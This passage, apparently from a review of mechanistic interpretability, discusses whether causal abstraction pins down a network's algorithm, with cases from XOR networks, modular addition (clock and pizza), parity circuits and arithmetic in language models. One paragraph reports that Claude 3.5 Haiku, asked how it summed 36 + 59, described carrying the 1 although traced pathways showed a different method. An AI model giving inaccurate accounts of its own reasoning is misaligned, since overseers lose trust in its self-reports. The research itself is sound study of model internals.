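Yet M is a translation of M*. We set *s*₁ equal to *d*₁, and let *s*₂ be 1 if *d*₁ and *d*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This recovers the right *s*₂ for every input, and no two settings of *d*₁ and *d*₂ give the same *s*₁ and *s*₂. But a simple intervention on M becomes a complicated operation on M*. To set *s*₁ to 1, we fix *d*₁ at 1 and replace the rule for *d*₂ with one that checks whether *a*₃ and *a*₄ are equal. Abstraction under translation allows such operations, so M* counts as implementing M.

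The translation also works in reverse, so M implements M*. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that translations can be combined with other exact transformations. Every abstraction under translation of M is therefore also one of M*, so this standard can never distinguish the two circuits.

Many people would deny that M* implements M, since M* never computes whether the second pair matches. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this intuition, but they don't think it follows from the idea of causal explanation alone. With the translation, we can correctly predict what happens under each intervention and control M* through M's variables. If we want to explain only one fixed input-output function, they find it hard to see what more we could ask for. Someone who denies that M* implements M can reply that rewriting the rule for *d*₂ replaces part of the circuit with part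 of M, so we may learn more about M than about M* from the operation.

### Any algorithm for almost any network

The translation from M* to M involves only two binary variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any one-to-one mapping of each layer's activations, a network that solves a task can be mapped to any algorithm for that task. Their theorem has five conditions:

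- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a list, even an endless one, as we can with strings of tokens
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- for every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer would lead to that output
- the network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task

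The second condition means that each layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough mapping can recover any quantity that depends on the input from them. The third helps with interventions that combine values from different inputs, by letting the mapping assign each combination to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call such a mapping a form of extreme overfitting, because it must be built around the network's exact behaviour. The theorem covers only interventions that use values some input can produce.

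Geiger and colleagues regard this as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. Putnam concluded that a system implements every automaton that shares its input-output behaviour. The theorem implies nearly the same for networks, even though the mapping must now respect causes and counterfactuals, as Chalmers wanted.

The theorem doesn't apply to network N because all of N's hidden neurons output 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which violates the second condition. N therefore can't implement an algorithm that keeps a copy of *a*₁ in the first hidden layer, since no mapping can recover *a*₁ when two inputs with different values of *a*₁ produce the same activations. Transformers rarely lose information this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that in exact arithmetic, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives different activations for different inputs.

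### Algorithms in untrained networks

A proof that these mappings exist doesn't show that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them with distributed alignment search. This method adjusts a mapping until interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. They measured success on new examples by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the predicted output.

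One experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on the task that M solves but with each object represented by a list of four numbers. With linear mappings, the accuracy for an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher might conclude that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

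They also tested Pythia models on the task that Sun and Toneva used, in which the model completes a sentence about two people by supplying the right name. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses that order to pick the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear mappings aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. After training, the alignment was less accurate for the two smaller models.

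These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model has no method for choosing between the two names, so the mapping must supply most of the method. Testing on new examples didn't expose the problem because those examples came from the same kind of data as the ones used to find the mapping.

The search sometimes failed, however. For an algorithm that first copies one object and then does everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their mappings, since the copied object seemed to be present in the activations. Geiger and colleagues think such difficulties are a reason to doubt that the theorem's mappings provide good causal explanations, even if those mappings exist in principle.

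### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Complicated mappings are not the only source of rival algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many in networks small enough to search exhaustively, without redescribing the activations at all. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler gates in several ways:

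| Inputs | OR | not both | XOR as "OR, and not both" | only the second | only the first | XOR as "one or the other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are different algorithms even by a fairly relaxed standard. The intermediate gates in "OR, and not both" give the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), but different values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The reverse is true of the other algorithm.

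Méloux and colleagues first tried to match each algorithm's gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This is possible because a network can keep all four inputs distinct in its activations and so contain the intermediate values of both algorithms.

They then started from the network and listed every circuit in it, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to the output. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate that were consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

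In a repeat of the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

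These numbers overstate the disagreement about algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, a distinction that matters more for editing the network than for knowing its method. The networks were also tiny and had only a few kinds of input, so wrong explanations were hard to rule out. But even one network that passes the test for both XOR algorithms shows that passing doesn't identify *the* algorithm.

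### Whether there has to be one answer

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and the paper argues that researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This explains why two accounts at different levels of detail can both be right. It doesn't fully deal with the XOR networks, where the rival explanations are at the same level and all consist of logic gates.

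Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network's learned structure contains an idealised explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can discover. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the activations in each layer, not just the outputs. By this standard M would be a poor explanation of M*, because it predicts a value for the second pair that M* never calculates. But the forward pass predicts every activation perfectly and still explains very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be short and understandable, and someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation.

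### Allowing only linear mappings

The most common remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not apply under this restriction, which also fits much of the evidence. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear mappings reached near-perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

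Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the length along that direction, so a linear mapping can't separate two positions of the same symbol. When they wrote, nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

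Linear mappings can also be too permissive. One such mapping turns network B's intermediate values into network A's, and under it, interventions on the two networks also match. If *r* is the activation of B's neuron and *s* is the value that B's direct connection carries, then B's output is 2*r* − *s*, and *r* − *s* corresponds to A's ReLU(−x).

Suppose the input is 3 and we replace ReLU(−x) with 2, its value on the input −2. A then returns 3 + 2 = 5. In B, we keep *r* at 3 and change *s* to 1, so that *r* − *s* is 2, and B returns 6 − 1 = 5. So if B's direct connection counts as a variable, A and B run the same algorithm by this standard. Anyone who disagrees needs a stricter rule, such as allowing only mappings that match whole neurons. That rule would exclude most trained networks, where even M is hard to find without a rotation.

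Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a worse failure, in which a linear mapping finds a variable that the network doesn't use. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Let *g* be the neuron's activation, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Let *n* be a value that the model does use, writing a singular verb if *n* is negative and a plural one if *n* is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" have *n* = −1.

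We can redescribe the activations as *u* = *g* and *w* = *n* − *g*, which is a linear and invertible change. For "the man", *u* is −1 and *w* is 0. If we set *u* to 1, its value for "the woman", and keep *w* at 0, then *n* = *w* + *u* becomes 1 and the model writes a plural verb. The experiment seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses the neuron that records gender. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear mapping of this kind exists whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

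Sutter and colleagues found a plausible real case in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations had failed to reveal a variable for carrying a 1, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping revealed one that seemed to work. For example, if we replace the carry in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

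Removing the two directions that the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. Changing the same signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the signal is a carry. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop isn't conclusive, but together these results suggest that the model adds in some other way.

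### Simplicity and use

We could instead prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Some evidence supports this for mappings. As the Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler mappings reached perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the simplest successful mapping reflects something the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers who used probes had the same problem and never settled how powerful a probe should be.

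Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one circuit explanation in their networks. They also ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation only because it has one more node. The number of nodes depends on which gates we treat as basic, much as the number of steps in Euclid's algorithm depends on whether we count division as one step.

Another remedy is to require that the matched activations represent something. Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries it, from its content, what it stands for. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions from Harding. The vehicle must carry information about its content, the system must use that information for the task, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent. In circuit M, for example, *s*₂ carries information about whether the second pair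 matches, the output depends on it, and we can make it misrepresent by setting it to 0 when the pair matches.

The condition about use rules out the neuron for gender, since nothing depends on that neuron, and casts doubt on the supposed carry in Llama. But Geiger and colleagues think that M* satisfies all three conditions if operations on the circuit, and not only its states, can be vehicles. If only states count, M* fails, because neither *d*₁ nor *d*₂ records whether the second pair matches. So representational content helps only after we decide what can be a vehicle, which is close to the question of which mappings to allow.

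### New inputs and new tasks

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. Suppose a child learns M's task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to do the task with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell whether two arrows match. If she fails, we would conclude she was using a narrower method. A claim about her algorithm is useful because it lets us predict what she will do with new pictures, which a mapping that fits only the tested pictures does not let us do.

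There is some evidence that this works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and others used linear mappings to find causal variables in models and could then predict the models' behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task. If the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, an unfamiliar version might give the price in Turkish lira.

If the inputs are always four binary digits, M and M* generalise identically, because they give the same output for all 16 possible inputs. They differ in how easily we can change them. Suppose the second pair should now count as a match only if both digits are 1. In M, we have to change one of the four rows in the table for *s*₂, whereas in M* we have to change four of the 16 rows in the table for *d*₂. A learner that works like M* might therefore need more examples to adapt than one that works like M.

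Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes a definition in which a network's algorithm depends on how quickly the network learns other input-output functions. On the standard view, a network implements an algorithm if it has parts that correspond to the steps, but Morrison points out that researchers have found such parts for only a handful of tasks.

Morrison's example is a network that learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It could get these outputs by doubling the input and adding 2, or by adding 1 and doubling the result. Morrison argues that 2x + 2 needs one adjustment to become 4x + 2 and two to become 4x + 4, whereas 2(x + 1) needs two adjustments to become 4x + 2 and one to become 4x + 4. A network that had memorised the four answers would need four adjustments in either case. He trained two networks with the same architecture but different starting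 weights on this function, then retrained each on six others. The first was faster at learning 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12, and the second was faster at learning 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2. He concludes that the first doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the reverse is true of the second.

The experiment shows that networks with nearly the same outputs on the training inputs can differ in what they learn easily. It is less clear whether they also differ in algorithm, because the number of adjustments needed to change what a network computes depends on how we write the algorithm. If we write 2(x + 1) as 2(1x + 1), we can turn it into 4x + 2 with one adjustment instead of two, by changing 1x to 2x. A real neuron has a weight multiplying x, as in the second form. Rescaling a ReLU neuron also changes how quickly ordinary training alters its output, though few people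 would say that it changes the network's algorithm.

Morrison accepts that his definition also makes the algorithm depend on the learning rule and the training data. Two copies of the same weight file, running on the same inputs, could therefore implement different algorithms because their owners would use different methods to train them further.

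## Do trained networks with the same behaviour use different algorithms?

Morrison compared his two networks on all four possible inputs. Modular addition also allows a complete check, but on a much larger domain. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. If P is 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and a computer can quickly run a small network on every one. Two networks that get every pair right have the same top answer for each, so they can differ only in the scores they give the possible answers or the steps they use to compute them.

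### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for P = 113. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

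Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. We can follow the method for 10 + 3 on a clock face, where neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart.

1. The network turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, which gives (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1).
2. It combines these by multiplication to get the position of the sum. The cosine is cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.87, and the sine is sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 0.5. This is the position at 30 degrees.
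3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this position. The answer 1 scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, and the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next number. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 moves a number by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

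A weighted sum of these five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the sum leaves out was raising the loss slightly. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing other frequencies did not. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

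These tests support the first and third steps more strongly than the second. The outputs of 433 of the network's 512 neurons closely fit a formula containing products of sines and cosines. This shows that the products are present, but a network could produce them without multiplying.

### Cutting a pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock and describe a rival to it. In an ordinary transformer, the weight that attention gives to each token depends on the tokens, so the attention layer can multiply something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*. Zhong and colleagues fixed these weights, so the layer could only add. Networks with this restriction still learned modular addition for P = 59, and the paper argues that they use another procedure, the pizza. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, it works like this:

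1. The network gives 10 and 3 the same positions as before, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. It averages them, which gives the midpoint (0.25, 0.07). This point is inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer.
3. It roughly doubles the angle by using absolute values. If the midpoint is (x, y), the new point is |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, or about (0.18, 0.09), in the direction of 27 degrees.
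4. It scores the possible answers as the clock does. The answer 1, at 30 degrees, is the closest and wins.

The absolute values are necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre, and absolute values treat both sides alike. For example, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15 degrees, but the midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, as network A does with two neurons. The trained networks use a more complicated version of the third step, which gives a better approximation.

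The pizza algorithm cannot add two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close enough that their midpoints are too near the centre to give clear scores. On a single circle, the clock algorithm's score for the right answer is always 1. The pizza's score is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are far apart. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

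Zhong and colleagues compared a typical network of each kind:

| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Similarity between the effects of changing *a*'s and *b*'s position (1 means identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance (low if the right answer's score depends on the distance between *a* and *b*) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

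The second row distinguishes adding from multiplying. Moving one position has the same effect as moving the other if the network first adds them, whereas if it multiplies them, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

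Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention between the two extremes. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks may combine both methods by using different circles for each. But even on this small domain, the two methods don't cover most of the networks. Both place the numbers on circles, but only 34% of the one-layer networks and less than 12% of the deeper ones did this. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' methods for future work.

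A clock network and a pizza network can give the same top answer for all 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, but their scores follow different patterns. Someone could therefore use the scores to tell these two networks apart without looking inside them.

But the scores can't always be used to tell whether a network multiplies its inputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a layer of ReLU neurons, each of which adds a wave that depends on *a* to a wave that depends on *b*. The waves have random starting points. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that such a network adds correctly approaches 1. The random starting points also make the effect of the distance between *a* and *b* average out, so a wide network's scores should look like the clock's even though the network never multiplies its inputs.

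### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us replace a calculation modulo a large number with several calculations modulo smaller numbers.

Suppose we want 50 + 51 with modulus 91, which is 7 × 13. Dividing 50 and 51 by 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Dividing them by 13 leaves 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 after we subtract 13. The number 10 is the only one from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This is the right answer, because 50 + 51 = 101 and 101 − 91 = 10.

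The theorem gives no such shortcut for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version. With modulus 66, a neuron whose wave repeats 11 times around the circle responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. With modulus 67, a similar neuron can't respond equally to a whole group, but still responds strongly to some numbers and weakly to others. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the right answer is the one consistent with all the frequencies.

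They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. For a modulus of P = 113, their formula shows that six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of the modulus. One exception was a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which used about P/2 frequencies.

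The paper tests this account on multilayer perceptrons (feedforward networks without attention) and transformers, each with one to four layers. Replacing neurons with fitted waves generally left accuracy unchanged, although later transformer layers needed waves in *a* + *b* as well as separate waves in *a* and *b*. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also has periodic features, which it combines using trigonometric identities when it adds numbers shown as pictures.

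McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They allow that clock and pizza circuits may likewise implement the abstract algorithm differently. In an appendix, they place it at Marr's computational level. If that level covers only which function is computed and why, any two networks that add correctly have the same description there, even if one of them stores all 12,769 answers in a table. But the abstract algorithm also specifies frequencies and how to combine them, which would exclude the stored table. It seems closer to a loose description at the algorithmic level, or to Peacocke's level 1.5. Clock and pizza circuits can therefore count as the same algorithm under this description and as different algorithms under Zhong and colleagues' more detailed one.

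Some of the same researchers later disputed the detailed description too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock could exist in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, and grouped the neurons after the attention layer by frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the disc of midpoints expected from the pizza. A clock should have placed them on the edge of a circle.

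They also found a third arrangement in a perceptron that received the two positions side by side instead of added together. Its neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. According to their theorem, the inputs form a disc if each neuron's two waves start at the same angle, and a torus if the two starting angles are independent.

This is strong evidence that the clock network has the pizza's geometry at one layer. Zhong and colleagues had also found that changing *a*'s position in the ordinary network had a very different effect from changing *b*'s. The evidence doesn't fully explain that difference, and independent tests of the attention step would help.

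### Circuits of two, three and four units

Researchers studying modular addition proposed particular methods and looked for them in networks. He et al. instead compared networks by the size of the smallest circuit that carries the information needed for a task. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six binary digits and track parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 otherwise. There are only 64 such sequences, and all 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

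To measure a circuit, they gave a network two different beginnings, such as 100 and 110. They copied the activations of some hidden units from the second run into the first, then gave the network the same three further digits. If the copied units carry the parity, the network should continue as if it had received 110. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

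They ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, which were trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The models did the task that Sun and Toneva used, choosing the right one of two names, and all six were at least 98.9% accurate. The table gives the highest success rates for copying two or three attention heads, and the number of heads needed to exceed each threshold.

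| Model | Best two heads | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The five models that share a recipe look alike at the 90% threshold, where only GPT-2 differs, but not at the 95% threshold. Circuit size can also change during training while accuracy stays high. At the 95% threshold, one model's circuit went from two heads to three and back to two over the second half of training.

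Two networks can use the same algorithm but have circuits of different sizes, because one has more redundancy. Suppose both networks keep the parity in one binary digit and flip it after every 1. One stores three copies of the digit, the other stores five, and each takes a majority vote. To change the answer, we have to replace two units in the first network and three in the second.

Two networks with the same circuit size can also use different methods. A network could use one unit for the parity of the first, third and fifth digits and another for the parity of the remaining digits, then combine the two to get its answer. We would have to replace both units, just as we have to replace two of the three copies in the majority vote. We could tell the methods apart by replacing one unit at a time, because changing one copy would never affect the majority, but changing either of the separate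 parities would always flip the answer.

### How many interventions a claim needs

The recurrent networks are small enough to test every set of units on all 512 combinations of beginnings and endings, but claims about circuits in language models depend on samples. He and colleagues prove a minimum for the number of interventions needed to certify a claim. If we accept a probability α of certifying a false claim, and want to be sure of eventually certifying a true one, we need on average at least

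ln(1/α) / D*

interventions. D* measures how much evidence each intervention gives, on average, against the closest alternative in which the claim is false.

Suppose we claim that a set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and its true rate is 94%. The closest alternative is a rate of exactly 90%, so

D* = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102.

With α = 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, and we need at least 293 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, we need at least 5,230, about 18 times as many, because the lead over the threshold is a quarter as large. He and colleagues' procedure needed more interventions, with medians of about 1,280 and 22,500 in the two cases, partly because it had to search among 42 possible sets.

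The number of interventions needed therefore depends on how far the success rate is from the threshold, regardless of how much the circuits differ in size. Certifying that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small took a median of 93,916 interventions, because the best three barely pass 90%. For two heads in the model with seed 81, the median was 391.

It is usually harder to show that no smaller circuit would work than to find a circuit that does. We can show that three heads are enough by finding one set that works, but to show that two are not enough we have to rule out every pair. In larger language models, this took about 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. He and colleagues did it for several Qwen2.5 models that recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the smallest circuit has two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and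 3-billion-parameter models.

### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar and others (2025) compared networks that produce the same image. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked from random variations. Kumar and others used ordinary training to make networks with a matching architecture reproduce the same images almost exactly.

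We can also display each neuron's contribution as an image. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, many of these images share the skull's left-right symmetry, and changing a single weight can open and close its mouth. In the trained network, the images are much less orderly, and changing one weight tends to distort several parts of the skull at once.

The interventions have different effects, which is good evidence that the networks' internals differ. It is weaker evidence that networks with the same behaviour usually differ internally, because each network learned only one image and the Picbreeder networks had an unusual history of human choices. The comparison also covers only points within the picture.

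### What deep linear networks show

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that two linear networks can compute the same function with very different hidden activations, and that linear networks with similar hidden activations can compute different functions. Linear networks multiply by weights and add but have no activation function, and they are simple enough to analyse exactly.

A network that returns 4x can multiply the input by 1 and then by 4, by 2 and then by 2, or by 8 and then by 0.5. It can also have a hidden unit that doesn't affect the output because its outgoing weight is zero.

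Braun, Grant and Saxe found that neither good performance on new data nor resistance to input noise forces the hidden activations to reflect the task, but resistance to noise in the weights does restrict those activations. If both weights in our example have small random errors of the same typical size, the expected squared error in the output is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 17 for weights of 1 and 4, about 64 for 8 and 0.5, and only 8 for 2 and 2. The irrelevant hidden unit can also add error, because noise in its zero weight would let its activation affect the output.

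They also ran simulations with non-linear networks. Their results weaken the case for inferring similar function from similar activations, or different function from different activations. The results provide less evidence about algorithms, because rescaling alone can produce differences in hidden activations.

### How language models add

Unlike networks trained only on modular addition, language models learn arithmetic from text alongside everything else. In 2024, Nikankin and others studied arithmetic in four models: GPT-J, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, and two sizes of Llama 3. They found that a small share of the neurons did most of the computation and that many of these neurons followed narrow rules. One neuron might respond when the answer is between 150 and 180, and another when an operand leaves a certain remainder after division. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers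 that fit its rule, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and others call this a bag of heuristics and contrast it with both a general algorithm and memorisation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that the same Pythia model, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B add with a version of the clock. They found that the models represent a number as a position on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models appear to combine the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b* and read the answer from it. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with points on the fitted helix, the replacements kept most of the activations' effect on the answer. They did not work out exactly how the neurons combine the helices, the same step that is in dispute for modular addition.

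Researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 by replacing parts of it with a stand-in that is easier to interpret. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5 and the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught at school, in which you carry the 1.

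| Study | Range of numbers |
|---|---|
| Nikankin and others | numbers and answers that each fit in one token, up to three digits in Llama 3 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Anthropic | two numbers from 0 to 99 |

Differences between models can't fully explain why the first two accounts differ, because both teams studied GPT-J and the same Pythia model. The accounts may partly describe the same activations at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, as does position on one of the helix's circles. Many such neurons could jointly represent the position on that circle. Anthropic's last-digit pathway would also fit this circle, and its estimate of the sum's size would fit the helix's straight line and the circle that repeats every 100 numbers.

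The accounts still predict different effects from damage. If the neurons follow separate rules, switching off the neurons for one range of answers should mostly harm sums in that range. If the model relies on a shared circle, damaging the circle should harm sums in every range. Nikankin and others found that switching off neurons with a given rule mainly affected the sums that rule covers, which supports their description of the neurons. The result doesn't rule out the helix, because removing a few neurons might distort only part of a circle.

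These models also don't all behave alike. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 98% of the time and GPT-J about 80%. Every number in these experiments fits in one token, so the results don't show how a model adds longer numbers, where it has to carry from one token to the next.

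## Which inputs do interpretability claims cover?

Most interpretability research is limited in the same way as the studies of addition, which covered only short numbers. Researchers run a network on chosen inputs, record or change its activations, and infer how it works. Their evidence covers only those inputs, so they need a further argument to apply the conclusion to others.

### The domain of each method

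Researchers who look for a circuit often start with a template. In 2022, Wang and others studied GPT-2 small on a task usually called indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to name the person who receives an object. Sun and Toneva also used this task. The names, places and objects in the sentences come from fixed lists, and one widely used version of the dataset has only eight objects.

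Automated circuit discovery uses a dataset of examples of a task, often made from such templates. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A program estimates how much each connection in the network matters to the answer on each example and averages these scores over the dataset. It then keeps only as many of the highest-scoring connections as it needs to reproduce the model's behaviour well enough. A connection that matters a lot for only 2% of the examples gets a low average score, so the program may drop it.

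Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what part of a network responds to. If a neuron only records whether the subject is plural, its activation on "the dogs" should work equally well in a sentence about "the cars". The tester makes many random swaps of this kind and checks whether the network still performs as well on average. Both the swaps and the average depend on a reference distribution of inputs.

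An interchange intervention copies an activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another, so it covers the pairs of inputs the tester chose. Geiger and colleagues' XNOR network passes every such test on binary inputs but gives the wrong answer for (300, 0, 1, 0).

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions, which researchers try to label. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Researchers train both to keep the average error low over a large collection of text. A direction the model uses only for a rare script or a secret phrase hardly affects that average, so the autoencoder may not learn it.

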